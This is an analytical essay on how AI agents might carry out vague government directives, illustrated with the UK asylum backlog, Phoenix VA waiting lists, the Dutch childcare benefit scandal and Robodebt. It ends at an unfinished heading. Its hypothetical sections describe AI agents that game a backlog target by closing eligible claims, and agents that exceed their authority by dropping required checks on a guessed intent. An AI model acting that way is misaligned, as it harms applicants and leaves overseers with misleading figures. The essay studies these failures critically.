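# Literal compliance and intent inference when AI agents carry out vague government directives

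## What a vague directive leaves open and how an AI agent can fill the gap

A directive is an order from a political leader or senior official that others must turn into concrete actions. Directives such as "reduce the backlog", "tighten eligibility" and "cut waste" are underspecified because they leave open what a term covers, which cases the leader has in mind, or what limits apply to the people who carry them out. For most of the history of modern government, officials did this work. Governments now also give some of it to AI systems. In 2025, the US Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), President Trump's cost-cutting office, used AI tools to help choose which contracts, regulations and grants to end.

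Suppose a minister orders a benefits office to "reduce the backlog of disability claims". The office has 40,000 undecided claims, of which 12,000 lack a medical report. It can close those 12,000 as incomplete, which would immediately cut the backlog by 30 per cent. It can also hire more doctors to assess claims, approve small claims without an assessment, or telephone clinics for the missing reports. Each option would reduce the backlog, and the minister did not say which to use, but the choice matters a great deal to the applicants.

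An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools, such as closing a case or sending a notice, rather than only giving advice. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, similarly defines agents as systems that perceive and act on their environment with some autonomy, using tools to reach specific goals, according to PPC Land's *OECD maps what agentic AI actually is*. The difference between acting and advising matters because advice still goes through a person, who may notice that the order was ambiguous. An agent's principal is the person or body it acts for. In the example, that could be the minister, the department or the head of the benefits office, and they may not want the same thing.

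An agent with access to the claims system could deal with the order in three ways. Literal compliance means carrying out the order as worded, regardless of its purpose. The agent would close files because the order requires the number of open files to fall. Intent inference means acting on a judgement of what the person giving the order wants, beyond its wording. The agent might conclude that the minister wants applicants to get their money sooner, and start telephoning clinics. A clarification request is a question the agent asks its principal before acting, because the order allows more than one reading. The agent might ask, "Do files without a medical report count, and may I close them?"

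Governments differ in how far they let agents act, and much of the public evidence consists of plans and rules. *Governing with agentic AI* (OECD Working Group on Agentic AI in Government, 2026) describes a move from tools that support decisions to systems that pursue goals, with a person setting the goal and the boundaries but not directing each step. The group's members, who come from several governments, think that capabilities are developing faster than the arrangements for governing them. The United Arab Emirates wants to use such systems to transform half of its government sectors, services and processes within two years (Gokulan, *UAE's next AI leap*). It has since issued a decree-law that requires human review of AI-generated decisions and bars AI systems from taking over the decision-making powers of authorities (The National, *UAE issues new rules for AI use in federal government*,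 2026). Australia's Digital Transformation Agency (2026) issued a standard in June under which authorised staff can monitor an agent, adjust its actions, and pause or stop it. The standard's *Whole of AI lifecycle* statements make a human accountable for what agents decide and accept two forms of oversight: a human "in the loop", who normally approves steps before they take effect, and a human "on the loop", who watches a system that runs by itself and intervenes when needed. In the United States, officials disagree in public. Rudolf Rojas, an IT manager at the Agriculture Department, said that his agency no longer has the resources for a human in the loop, though he would give agents only minimal privileges (Will, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*, 2026). An adviser at Customs and Border Protection, speaking at the same event, wanted to keep a human in the loop.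 These are two officials' opinions, and the Emirati figure is a target, so it remains unclear how many cases agents already decide without human oversight.

### Terms, cases and limits

The gaps in a directive are of different kinds, and an agent that notices one kind can easily miss another.

Some directives leave unclear what a term covers. Suppose a finance minister orders all departments to cut spending on consultants. The word certainly covers a strategy firm that prepares a department's presentations, but people could disagree about whether it covers engineers who inspect dams under contract. In a British hospital, a consultant is a senior specialist doctor. An agent that searched contracts and payrolls for the word would find all of them, and only someone who knows how different offices use it would see the problem.

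In other orders the wording is clear, but the leader hasn't specified which cases are covered. For example, a minister might order an office to "halve the time it takes to issue a building permit" without saying whether this includes applications already in the queue, or chemical plants as well as houses. If the office measures its success by the average time, it can meet the target by deciding applications for garages and garden sheds within a day, while a block of flats waits as long as before.

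A vague directive can also leave limits unstated. A treasury that orders its staff to "collect overdue fines" has named the cases and the action, but not the legal or budget limits. The law may require written notice and time to object before the state takes money from someone's wages. If an agent sends 200,000 letters in a week, thousands of people will telephone, and somebody has to pay the staff who answer. Fairness is the hardest limit to write down. A company that has ignored reminders for three years and a patient who was in hospital when the reminder arrived both owe overdue fines, but most people would want the office to treat them differently.

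A missing limit is easier to overlook than an unclear word, because nothing in the sentence points to it. An agent that asks about every ambiguous term would ask what "consultants" means, but it could carry out "collect overdue fines" without asking what limits apply.

### Three meanings of intent

Inferring intent assumes that an intent exists. In government, "intent" can mean what the leader privately wants, the purpose stated in the directive, or the purpose of the statute under which the office acts. These often match, but they can differ, as in this order: "Reduce the backlog of disability claims by March, so that people stop waiting so long for an answer."

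If the minister faces a budget debate in April and privately wants a lower figure to quote, every closed file counts the same, and the agent should take the easiest files first. The stated purpose is to end long waits, so an agent serving that purpose should start with the oldest files. The statute exists to provide an income for people who are too ill to work, so an agent guided by it would look for the applicants in greatest need, however long they have waited and however difficult their files are. All three are defensible readings of the directive, but they can treat the same applicant very differently. A seriously ill applicant who applied two months ago and has a complicated file would be near the end of the queue if the agent serves the minister's private wish, somewhere behind the long-waiting claims if it serves the stated purpose, and near the front if it serves the statute.

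The evidence for each kind of intent also differs. An agent has to piece together a minister's private wish from speeches, remarks and earlier decisions, and the minister can later deny it. The stated purpose is on paper, but politicians sometimes write such clauses for the newspapers rather than for the office that carries them out. The statute is public and binding, but statutes often have more than one purpose. A disability law usually aims both to support people who cannot work and to keep out people who can, and it does not settle how much delay the second aim justifies.

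Courts do not give equal weight to the statute, the stated purpose and the minister's private wishes. In *Padfield* (1968), which concerned a complaint from milk producers, the House of Lords held that a minister must use a statutory power to promote the policy and objects of the Act that grants it. A wish that runs against the Act therefore gives an official no authority, however sure the official is that the minister holds it. The minister's wishes still matter because most statutes leave room for several lawful policies, and an elected minister has a better claim to choose among them than an official or a piece of software. A sensible order of priority would be for the statute to set the limits, the stated purpose to guide the choice within them, and a private wish to count only so far as the minister is prepared to put it in writing. This can still be difficult to apply to a single file,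 since someone has to judge what the statute allows.

### Why leaders give vague orders, and how officials have filled them in

Orders are often vague for good reason. One reason is that the person giving the order lacks detailed knowledge. A minister answers for dozens of programmes and cannot know that 12,000 files lack a medical report. If the minister tried to specify every step, many would probably be wrong, so it is better to leave the details to people who know the files.

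Another reason for vagueness is disagreement among allies. Two parties in a coalition can both vote for "tighter eligibility" as long as nobody asks who will lose the benefit. A precise text would reopen their quarrel. Leaders also use vagueness to avoid blame. If closing incomplete files turns into a scandal, a minister who only asked for a smaller backlog can say that the office went too far.

These motives matter when an agent chooses between guessing and asking, because they may determine whether the minister replies quickly or not at all. A minister who lacks knowledge will probably welcome a clarification request, because it supplies the missing fact. If the vague wording holds a coalition together, the minister may be unable to answer without losing an ally. A minister who wants to avoid blame has a reason not to answer.

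Career civil servants have traditionally filled the gaps with their knowledge of the law and of the office's customs, and by asking. They send the notice that the statute requires even if the minister never mentioned it. They also know, for example, that the last campaign against the backlog left out claims under appeal, and why. A permanent civil service preserves this knowledge when ministers change. When law and custom don't settle a question, a clerk asks the head of the unit, and on larger questions a senior official sends the minister a note with options and a recommendation. Much of this leaves the minister's order unchanged, though the office works from a far more detailed version of it.

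British law gives officials a good reason to be careful with that version. Romeo (2026) recalled the Carltona principle in *Rewiring the State and the Future Civil Service*, a lecture she gave as Cabinet Secretary, the country's most senior civil servant. Under this principle, which a Court of Appeal case established in 1943, officials' decisions are not distinct from those of ministers. An official who decides what "backlog" means is therefore legally using the minister's power. The 1943 case concerned human officials, and it does not settle whether an AI agent's choice would also count as the minister's decision.

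The older practice had faults too. Romeo also described her second day as a civil servant, in 2000. The facilities team had given her an office meant for a higher grade, and by the evening they had removed her six chairs with arms and brought four without, to match her actual rank. She said that probably nobody had intended to spend public money on this, but it resulted from "a set of rules designed to achieve something else". The facilities team followed those rules even though, as humans, they could presumably have asked whether the exchange was worth the trouble.

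### What can go wrong with each approach

The chair example is a harmless case of literal compliance. The order about disability claims can illustrate the more serious failures that concern critics of literal compliance and critics of intent inference.

| Approach | Failure it is said to invite | Example: "Reduce the backlog of disability claims" |
|---|---|---|
| Literal compliance | Perverse results: the action fits the wording and defeats the purpose | The agent closes 12,000 incomplete files, and the applicants have to start again |
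| Literal compliance | Exploited loopholes: someone uses the wording to avoid the work | The office registers new claims as "enquiries", which do not count towards the backlog |
| Intent inference | Overreach: the agent does more than its principal authorised | The agent stops asking for medical evidence because it concludes that the minister wants speed |
| Intent inference | Policy made by a guess nobody sees | The agent treats three months of silence as withdrawal of a claim, a rule that no one approved |

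Literal compliance is nevertheless predictable. An applicant, auditor or judge can check the action against the directive's wording, but not against a guess about what the minister had in mind. Literal compliance also rightly leaves responsibility with the leader, who has to change the order if they dislike the result. These advantages shrink as the wording gets vaguer, because if "backlog" has four possible meanings, an agent that claims to follow the wording alone has still chosen one of them.

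One argument for intent inference is that no leader can foresee every file. Employees fill in what their instructions leave out, and we would think badly of a new employee who closed 12,000 claims in one night and pointed to the wording of the directive. Inference can also protect people, because an agent that understands why the benefit exists may hesitate before it cuts off a sick applicant over a missing form. But the same freedom allows the agent to act on a mistaken view of the minister's wishes, and no one can tell a good guess from a bad one without examining the files.

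An AI agent's guess can also affect more cases than an official's. An official who misreads an order usually does so only on their own files, and colleagues who read it differently may object. An agent can apply one reading to all 40,000 claims in an afternoon, and people can later find out what that reading was only if the records show it. Graham (2026), in *National Archives says agencies' AI use does not automatically create federal records*, reported on US guidance from August, which sets out when agencies should preserve AI-related material but offers no single rule for all of them. An agency could thus keep the notice that closed a claim and have no duty to keep the exchange in which the agent settled on its reading. The Australian standard, from the Digital Transformation Agency, goes further. It says agencies "should" capture the information that record-keeping requires, including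 the inputs and outputs of the whole process and the prompts, or written instructions, that agents create, whereas they "must" ensure human accountability. Even a complete log may not explain why the agent preferred one reading to another, which is the argument for a separate interpretation memo, a dated record of how someone read the order and who approved that reading.

An agent that asks for clarification avoids both applying the words blindly and guessing without telling anyone, if it recognises that it needs to ask. Asking takes time, and an agent that asks about every file saves no work. It also requires a person with the authority and time to reply. Rojas told his audience that his agency lacks the staff to keep a human in the loop. An office in that position will also struggle to answer its agents' questions.

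## "Reduce the backlog": asylum claims in Britain and hospital waiting lists in the United States

Human staff have already worked under orders much like the one to the disability benefits office. In Britain, a prime minister promised to abolish a backlog of asylum claims in about a year. In the United States, the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals for former members of the armed forces, set its clinics a goal of seeing new patients within 14 days. Inspectors later examined both efforts in detail, including what staff did when the reported number no longer reflected the work behind it.

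### The British pledge

Prime Minister Rishi Sunak told Parliament on 13 December 2022 that he expected to "abolish the backlog of initial asylum decisions" by the end of 2023 (Sunak, 2022, *PM statement on illegal migration*). An initial decision grants or refuses asylum before any appeal. Sunak promised to double the number of caseworkers and triple productivity, with shorter guidance, fewer interviews and less paperwork.

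"Backlog" could have meant every undecided claim. On 29 January 2023, Suella Braverman, then Home Secretary, wrote to a parliamentary committee that the promise covered only "legacy" claims, those made before new asylum rules took effect on 28 June 2022. There were 92,601 of these in November 2022, according to a letter by Chote (2024), who then chaired the UK Statistics Authority, the regulator of official statistics. In her letter, which was public, Braverman interpreted a vague promise in a way that excluded newer claims, which were increasing. Undecided claims from after the cut-off date rose from 43,742 at the end of 2022 to 91,350 a year later, according to The Press and Journal, a Scottish newspaper.

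The Home Office, the ministry in charge of asylum, did become much faster. Neal (2024), then the independent chief inspector of borders and immigration, found in *An inspection of asylum casework* that the average caseworker completed four interviews or decisions in December 2022 and ten in October 2023. He credited the pledge with releasing resources that the department should have found without it. For nationalities that almost always received asylum, the department replaced the interview with a questionnaire where possible, and more than 13,000 adults gained asylum under this streamlined process. The pace rose further as the deadline approached, and in the four weeks to 17 December 2023 the department made 20,481 initial decisions, more than in the whole of 2021.

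The Home Office's *Additional statistics relating to Illegal Migration (December 2023)* (2024) records 112,138 initial decisions between 1 January and 28 December 2023, 86,800 of them on legacy claims. Only 77,019 of the 112,138 decisions were rulings on whether someone should have asylum (51,469 grants and 25,550 refusals). The other 35,119 were "non-substantive", a category for withdrawn claims, void claims and applicants who had died. Non-substantive outcomes had made up an even larger share of a much smaller total in 2022. But withdrawals rose more than fourfold, from 5,255 in 2022 to 24,027 in 2023, according to The Press and Journal, while decisions of all kinds rose about three and a half times.

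A claim can count as withdrawn even if the applicant has not given up. Officials can treat it as withdrawn when someone misses an interview or returns a form late, and new rules in August 2023 let them do so in more situations, according to the Migration Observatory's *The UK's asylum backlog* (2023). The think tank IPPR's *Quick decisions on asylum ‘could come back to haunt’ the Home Office* (2024) reports over 8,000 withdrawals in the last quarter of 2023, three quarters of them implicit withdrawals like these. The first version of the questionnaire was only in English and on paper, and applicants had 20 days to return it. Organisations that work with asylum seekers told Neal about people who lost their claims for failing to return a questionnaire that had never reached them. The department later put the form online and allowed 30 days.

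James Cleverly, who had become Home Secretary by the deadline, gave another explanation when asked about 17,000 people with withdrawn claims. He said that some would have left the country and others had "slipped out of the system" to work illegally, Mitchell (2024) reported in *The Independent*. This is surely true of some of them, but nobody can say how many, because the department put only one withdrawn claim through its formal quality check between January and October 2023. *Streamlined asylum processing*, an evaluation of the reforms, warned that wrong withdrawals would lead to legal challenges and fresh claims, which would take up some of the time saved.

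Neal found that staff foresaw many of the problems with how the department carried out the order, but their superiors didn't listen. Senior officials also told managers not to consult lawyers and charities before introducing the questionnaire, although those groups could have pointed out its faults. Ministers had most decision-making teams concentrate on more than 12,000 Albanian claims, which many staff thought delayed everyone else's.

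### What "cleared" meant

On 2 January 2024 Sunak announced on social media that the government had cleared "the backlog of asylum decisions". At that point 4,537 legacy claims still had no initial decision, and the overall backlog stood at 98,599, according to BBC News' *Rishi Sunak rebuked by stats watchdog over asylum backlog claim*.

The Home Office replied that the remaining legacy claims were "hard cases", typically involving applicants whose age officials had to verify, or who had serious medical problems or suspected criminal convictions. According to BBC News' *James Cleverly insists older asylum case backlog dealt with*, Cleverly argued that staff had reviewed every legacy claim and reclassified about 4,500 as complex. This is a serious defence, because a caseworker who rushes an age check to meet a deadline may place a child among adults, and leaving such a claim open can be more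 responsible.

Chote accepted that there might be "a perfectly good case" for excluding these claims, but objected that the government had not made that case when it announced the target or when Braverman clarified the target in January 2023. He wrote that an ordinary reader would take "cleared" to mean that nothing was left, so some people might feel misled. If Braverman's letter had included a sentence about age disputes and criminal checks, the 4,537 claims would have counted as a stated exception instead of looking like an excuse a year later.

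The Home Office's *Response to an inspection of asylum casework* (2024) said that officials had sped up the process "whilst maintaining the integrity of the system". The department also accepted Neal's recommendation to check withdrawn claims and cited a quality assurance team it had created in December 2023.

The problem persisted under a later government. In *An inspection of asylum casework*, Tuckett (2026), the current chief inspector, reported that the whole backlog had fallen to about 58,500 by October 2025, but that the main decision-making units had missed their quality targets for over two years. When the department's own casework team sampled 47 decisions to grant asylum, it found that 37 rested on insufficient evidence. The sample was small, but it shows that haste can also produce unsupported decisions in the applicant's favour. Tuckett also noted a growing backlog of appeals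 but did not investigate whether poor decisions had caused it. He attributed the decline in quality partly to rushed recruitment and compressed training, so the targets were only part of the cause.

### The waiting lists in Phoenix

The British target counted claims, while the American one measured the time from a recorded start date to the patient's visit. This gave staff another way to improve the figure, since they could shorten a waiting time by recording a later start date instead of having a doctor see the patient earlier.

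VA clinics measured a new patient's wait from the date a clerk created an appointment in the scheduling system. If no appointment was available, the clerk was supposed to put the veteran on an official electronic waiting list, and the wait was measured from that date instead. In 2013 Sharon Helman, the director of the VA hospital system in Phoenix, Arizona, had what she called a "Wildly Important Goal". By the end of September, more than 40 per cent of new primary care patients were to have a visit within 14 days of the date staff created their appointment.

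The measure therefore left out veterans who had neither an appointment nor a list entry. In April 2014 about 1,400 people were on the official list, and over 3,500 more were waiting without being on it, according to the VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Alleged Patient Deaths, Patient Wait Times, and Scheduling Practices* (2014). Roughly 1,800 had asked for an appointment when they enrolled, and their names sat in a computer-generated report that the scheduling department did not use. Others had telephoned a helpline, where staff printed their details instead of booking a visit. Some clerks kept such printouts in their desks for days or weeks. Staff told one veteran when he enrolled on 3 April 2014 that he would go on the list, but they did not add him until 6 May, so the first month of his wait did not count.

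For established patients, the wait was measured from the "desired date", the day the patient wanted to come. Of 40 primary care schedulers and supervisors, 30 told investigators that they entered a date based on what was available. A clerk would find the next free slot, ask whether it suited the patient, leave the program, and then record that slot as the desired date, which made the wait zero days. In the 2013 financial year, 66 per cent of established patients' primary care appointments in Phoenix supposedly involved no wait.

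Recording a date that the patient never chose makes the record false, but waiting to create an appointment requires no false entry and fits the wording of Helman's goal. VA policy forbade both practices, since staff were not to keep any waiting list besides the official one. An AI agent that knew the target but not the policy could still build up the same hidden queue with only accurate entries.

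Investigators measured the time between the first request and the visit for a sample of 226 new patients' appointments. The official data showed an average wait of 24 days, with 43 per cent of patients waiting longer than 14 days. The actual average was 115 days, and about 84 per cent had waited longer than 14 (VA Office of Inspector General, *Review of Patient Wait Times, Scheduling Practices, and Alleged Patient Deaths*, interim report, May 2014). At least a quarter of these patients had received some other care in the meantime, for example in the emergency department.

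Helman had written in her self-assessment that half of new patients got an appointment within 14 days. The final report put the share at about 16 per cent for August 2013, the month her claim was based on, and 13 per cent for the full year. Her performance rating had earned her a 1.5 per cent pay rise and an $8,495 award, but VA later took both back.

The scandal became famous for an allegation that 40 veterans had died while waiting. Investigators found that 40 patients had died while on the official list, but this alone does not show that waiting killed them. They reviewed the records of 3,409 patients and found 28 with clinically significant delays in care. Six of the 28 had died, but the investigators could not conclude that the delays had caused the deaths.

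One episode in Phoenix closely resembles the literal agent that closes incomplete files. In January 2014 the hospital had too few urologists, so managers stopped doctors from making new outpatient referrals and closed 344 pending ones on two days. They had not first worked out how the patients would get care. The VA Office of Inspector General reviewed 115 of the affected veterans and found that 68 had never received a urology appointment. A few of them no longer wanted or needed one, and three had died.

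### Who could have objected

Managers in Phoenix denied that anyone had ordered the manipulation. Scheduling supervisors said the report listing waits over 14 days was a tool for correcting errors, although 11 staff told investigators they had "fixed" appointments on it or been told to do so. The head of primary care had asked whether clerks were deliberately leaving later slots empty and was told they were not. He blamed poor management of the list. In 2012, Helman had told supervisors to report anyone, including her, who asked them to break the rules.

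A better defence is that the staff could not have met the goal properly. VA's own nationwide audit concluded that the 14-day target was "simply not attainable" given the growing demand and the doctors available. The audit called it a failure of leadership to impose the target before finding out what resources it required. Inspectors found the same kinds of manipulation at many other VA facilities, which also suggests that the problem was not just unusually dishonest clerks in Phoenix.

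Some employees spoke up. In July 2013, after the director's office had announced "extraordinary" progress, a program analyst wrote that veterans were waiting 6 to 20 weeks before anyone created their appointment. An ethics consultation then recommended publishing the number of people on the waiting list alongside the waiting times, which would have made the times much harder to misread. The hospital did not publish the number, saying that clinics were still introducing the list. After the interim report, VA removed the 14-day goal from employees' performance contracts.

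### An invented benefits office

The following example is invented, and its numbers serve only to compare possible readings of an order. A benefits office has 10,000 pending claims, and its staff can properly decide 3,000 of them in 90 days. A minister orders the office to halve the backlog in that time and gives the task to an AI agent. For simplicity, no new claims arrive, and each of the first three agents reaches the target through 5,000 actions of a single kind.

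| How the agent treats the order | What it does | Claims pending on day 90 | What that count hides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal compliance | Closes 5,000 claims with missing papers | 5,000 | 3,000 eligible people without payments |
| Infers a wish for faster service | Approves 5,000 claims without checks | 5,000 | 400 payments to ineligible people |
| Infers a wish for lower spending | Refuses 5,000 doubtful claims | 5,000 | Eligible people among those refused |
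| Asks | Reports that proper work falls 2,000 short | 7,000, unless the minister changes the plan | Which 3,000 claims the office chose to decide |

The literal agent closes files that lack a document. If 60 per cent of the affected applicants were eligible, 3,000 people lose payments. If half of them reapply, 1,500 claims return, and the real backlog is 6,500. Most may return after day 90, when the minister has already announced success, and the office may register them as new claims. The other 1,500 eligible people never reapply, and the statistics do not distinguish them from ineligible applicants.

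The agent that infers a wish for speed picks the 5,000 claims that look strongest and pays them all. If 8 per cent are ineligible, 400 payments are wrong, but 4,600 eligible people are paid within 90 days, more than the office could have paid with proper checks. On these numbers, this agent does the least damage of the three that meet the target, and some ministers would welcome the result. However, nobody authorised it to drop the checks, which the law may require. It also cannot know that the error rate is 8 per cent without checking a sample, and the rate would probably rise once people learned that the office pays without checking.

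The agent that infers a wish for lower spending, the motive behind many benefit crackdowns, reads the order in the opposite way. If the claims it refuses as doubtful are the same 5,000 files with missing papers, it harms the same 3,000 eligible people as the literal agent. The paperwork looks better because the office can present the 5,000 refusals as decisions on the merits. Some of the people wrongly refused will appeal, and another body usually counts those appeals in its own backlog.

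The agent that asks tells the minister that proper work can remove 3,000 claims in 90 days, 2,000 fewer than ordered. At the current pace, halving the backlog would take 150 days. To do it in 90, the office would need two-thirds more capacity, or permission to check some claims less thoroughly and accept more mistakes. The minister can choose among these, and the choice could go into an interpretation memo. The drawback of asking is that, if nothing changes, 7,000 people will still be waiting on day 90, many of them eligible. Even an honest count also leaves out how difficult the remaining claims are. If the office decides the 3,000 easiest claims first, the next 3,000 will take longer, much as the British department was left with age disputes and criminal checks.

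### The error an auditor would notice first

An auditor would probably notice the 400 wrong payments first, because each has a recipient, an amount and a file without the necessary evidence. If the benefit is £500 a month, the wrong payments cost £200,000 a month, and the auditor can trace all of it. The literal agent's closures withhold £1.5 million a month from eligible people, but that sum appears in the accounts as lower spending.

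Audits of payments can detect mistakes in both directions. The VA Office of Inspector General cited an earlier audit of fees for outside care that estimated $225 million in overpayments and $52 million in underpayments in one year. But an auditor cannot find an underpayment to someone whose claim the agent has closed, because that person receives no payment. Wrongful refusals would come to light next, when tribunals overturned them. Wrongful closures might show up only as a puzzling rise in new applications, and the 1,500 people who gave up might never be detected.

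Even the Phoenix investigators' samples of completed appointments left out everyone who was still waiting. The investigators found those veterans by searching enrolment reports, helpline printouts and desk drawers. An auditor of the benefits office would likewise have to sample the applications it received and follow them to the end, rather than sample its payments or decisions. Otherwise the office is likely to correct its agent only for the errors that auditors report. The agent would become stricter about paying people but no more careful about closing their claims, although the closures wronged 3,000 people and 400 payments were wrong.

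## "Tighten eligibility": benefit crackdowns in the Netherlands and Australia

In the 2010s the Dutch and Australian governments both wanted their benefit offices to recover more of the money paid to people who were not entitled to it, the error that auditors notice first. Both later had to compensate people whom the offices had wrongly pursued. Dutch officials applied a rule so strictly that a parent who lacked proof for a few hundred euros could lose a whole year's childcare benefit, which resembles literal compliance. Australian officials designed an unlawful debt scheme, later known as Robodebt, to produce savings that they knew ministers wanted, which resembles intent inference. The inquiries into the two scandals only partly support this contrast.

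### All or nothing in the Netherlands

The Netherlands has helped parents pay for childcare since 2005. The Ministry of Social Affairs and Employment makes the policy, while the tax authority pays the allowance in advance and checks later whether the parent was entitled to it. Parents must pay part of the cost themselves. Under what became known as the "all or nothing" approach, a parent who could not prove full payment of this contribution, or whose contract lacked a signature, lost the allowance for the entire year. The tax authority then demanded all of it back, even though the money had already gone to the childcare provider.

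*Unprecedented injustice* (2020), the Dutch House of Representatives' report of a parliamentary inquiry, gives the fullest account and includes a simplified example from the legal scholar Scheltema. A parent receives an allowance of €10,000 and owes a contribution of €1,300. The childcare centre has received the €10,000 and €1,000 of the contribution, but the parent has no proof for the last €300 and so must repay the full €10,000, more than 33 times the unproven sum. Parents with the lowest incomes received the largest allowances, so they generally faced the largest demands for repayment.

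Coalition agreements in 2010 and 2012 had already promised a tougher line on fraud. In the spring of 2013, the media exposed a Bulgarian gang that had used fake addresses to collect housing and healthcare benefits. Frans Weekers, the junior minister responsible for the tax authority, went to its benefits department in person to say that enough was enough. The department got €25 million for extra checks, but it had to recoup that sum every year by reducing incorrect awards. Weekers testified that he knew about this plan but not how officials would carry it out.

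A new team targeted childcare agencies that it suspected of organising fraud, and the tax authority stopped the allowances of whole groups of parents who used them. Senior officials assumed that 80 per cent of these parents were in the wrong, although they had no data to support this. In 2015 they noted that they should raise the "dilemma" of the innocent 20 per cent with politicians. The item stayed on their list for a long time and then disappeared, and the inquiry found no evidence that they had ever raised it.

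A cabinet committee under Prime Minister Mark Rutte had sent a mixed message. It stressed a hard line, but its letter to parliament in late 2013 distinguished deliberate fraud from honest mistakes and called for proportionate action. The committee had almost no influence on the tax authority's methods. Rutte later acknowledged that its emphasis on toughness might have made the people carrying out the policy feel they could cross boundaries.

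Officials could also decide that a debt resulted from "malice or gross negligence". A parent with this label could not get a repayment plan suited to their income. They had to repay everything in 24 equal instalments, and the authority could seize their car or force the sale of their home if they failed to pay. Between 25,000 and 35,000 people received the label from 2012 to 2019. A later random check suggested that 94 per cent of the labels were unjustified by present-day criteria. A February 2016 memo proposed applying the label automatically to every parent who owed more than €3,000, so that the office could quickly clear 7,000 requests for repayment plans. The inquiry could not establish what happened to the proposal.

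These figures count labels rather than families. The number of parents whom officials accused of fraud in one way or another was also in the tens of thousands, according to DutchNews' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024). Rutte's cabinet resigned over the scandal in January 2021 (DutchNews, 2023). Three years later, many parents were still waiting for effective compensation. One couple told DutchNews that they were still fighting to get their children back from a foster home (*Childcare benefit victims criticise slow pace of redress*, 2024).

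### Did the law require it?

In 2009, four years before the Bulgarian case, the tax authority asked the State Advocate, the government's lawyer, whether it could set the allowance at zero when a parent had not paid the contribution. The State Advocate replied that the authority could award a smaller allowance and should judge each case on its merits, but that the strict reading was "arguable". The authority chose the strict reading because it saw such parents as fraudsters. The rule therefore predates the pressure of 2013, which explains only how widely and harshly officials applied it.

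The Childcare Act makes the allowance depend on the parent's ability to pay and the cost of the childcare. The General Act on Means-Tested Benefits adds that when a revision leads to a demand for repayment, the parent owes the full amount demanded. It does not specify how large that amount is when the parent has paid most of the costs.

The Council of State, the highest court for such disputes, nevertheless held for years that the law did not permit a partial allowance. In June 2016 it ruled explicitly that officials could not take account of costs a parent had provably paid. On 23 October 2019 it reversed itself and ruled that the same provisions did permit a partial allowance, which meant that officials also had to weigh the harm to the parent against the purpose of the decision.

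The tax authority had a serious argument for the strict rule. If parents who overstated their costs lost only the excess, they could overstate and hope to avoid a check, since at worst they would get the allowance they were due. The court accepted the need for deterrence but not the loss of the entire allowance. A fine for deliberate overstatement would also deter parents, without punishing those who had merely lost a receipt.

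The Dutch House of Representatives concluded that the approach did not follow explicitly from the law or from its passage through parliament. Parts of it went beyond the law's text. For example, a government advisory committee pointed out that the law did not require a signature on the childcare contract, although officials and courts both insisted on one. Legislators also share the blame, because in 2004 they left out a recommended hardship clause that would have allowed exceptions in extreme cases. The cabinet in effect argued that an office handling so many payments should operate mechanically.

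Once the courts had endorsed the strict reading, officials had little legal freedom to abandon it. In late 2012 Weekers wanted the clients of one childcare agency to pay only their missing contributions. That December the Council of State upheld full recovery. His officials told him that no other legal option remained, and he gave way. But the tax authority had sought such rulings. Zijlstra, a law professor who analysed the case law for the inquiry, thought it conceivable, though not probable, that the court would have abandoned the strict reading sooner if the authority had argued for a milder one.

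### How Robodebt invented debts

The Department of Human Services, which paid benefits, proposed the Australian scheme, while the Department of Social Services was responsible for policy. Entitlement depended on a person's income in each fortnight, but the tax office could supply only the income for a whole year. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) explains that the scheme therefore divided the annual income equally among the year's 26 fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported. If the average was higher, Human Services inferred that the person had under-reported their income and invited them to prove otherwise. If they did not, it demanded repayment.

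Suppose someone earns A$2,000 in each of 13 fortnights, then loses the job and spends the next 13 fortnights on benefits, correctly reporting no income. Their annual income is A$26,000, so averaging assigns A$1,000 to every fortnight, including those without work. Under an invented rule that pays A$600 a fortnight and deducts 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$200, an income of A$1,000 would reduce the benefit to A$200. The scheme would therefore find an overpayment of A$400 in each of the 13 fortnights on benefits and claim A$5,200 from someone who owes nothing.

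Averaging is accurate for someone who earns the same amount all year, but it can also miss real under-reporting. A person who concealed one fortnight's pay of A$2,000 would average only A$77 a fortnight, below the threshold in this example. Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the Royal Commission on the scheme, explained in The Conversation's *Why robodebts use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that people without standard full-time jobs were unlikely to have stable earnings. Averaging was a particular problem for students because the academic year and the tax year do not coincide.

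The scheme reached back to the 2010–11 financial year, so people had to find old payslips to disprove what the department had inferred from an average. By Christmas 2016 the scheme was sending out more than 20,000 notices a week, according to LSJ's *Crude cruel and unlawful robodebt royal commission findings*. The Royal Commission's report, in a passage reproduced by Self-Employed Australia, calls the idea that averaging alone could prove a debt "unsound in the first place".

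### What officials did with the legal advice

Lawyers in the Department of Social Services warned in 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law. James Cook University's *Justice for Robodebt* reports that a February 2015 memo to Scott Morrison, then Minister for Social Services, put gross savings at A$1.2 billion and included the department's advice that the plan would need new legislation. Morrison approved further work on it. The proposal that went to a cabinet committee that March mentioned neither averaging nor the legal problem, and the committee approved it as part of the budget.

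The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Mark Withnell, a senior manager at Human Services, had intentionally misled officials of the other department while this proposal was being prepared. Kathryn Campbell, the head of Human Services, accepted that the proposal was apt to mislead cabinet but called her failure to correct it an oversight. The Royal Commission rejected this explanation and found, in the passage quoted by Crikey, that she "chose to stay silent", knowing that Morrison wanted the proposal and that the promised savings depended on averaging. On this account, nobody had to order her to hide the problem because she already knew what the minister wanted.

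Other officials objected. Mark Gladman, a senior lawyer at Human Services, told the Royal Commission that he had raised concerns in 2017, according to InDaily's *Govt robodebt legal advice ‘lame, unconvincing’* (2023). Outside criticism led the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, to examine the scheme that year. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Serena Wilson, a deputy head of Social Services, intentionally misled that investigation. In April 2017 the Ombudsman concluded that the scheme was lawful, and the scheme continued. It ended in November 2019, after the government's Solicitor-General advised that aspects of averaging were unlawful and Deanna Amato challenged her debt in court.

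According to Victoria Legal Aid, which represented Amato, the government agreed in a 2020 settlement to repay more than A$751 million and to pay A$112 million in compensation to about 400,000 people. The New Daily (2023) puts the total settlement at A$1.2 billion, equal to the gross savings in the memo to Morrison. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* reports more than 500,000 victims. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation, after the claimants' lawyers reopened the case with evidence from the Royal Commission.

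### Who was to blame

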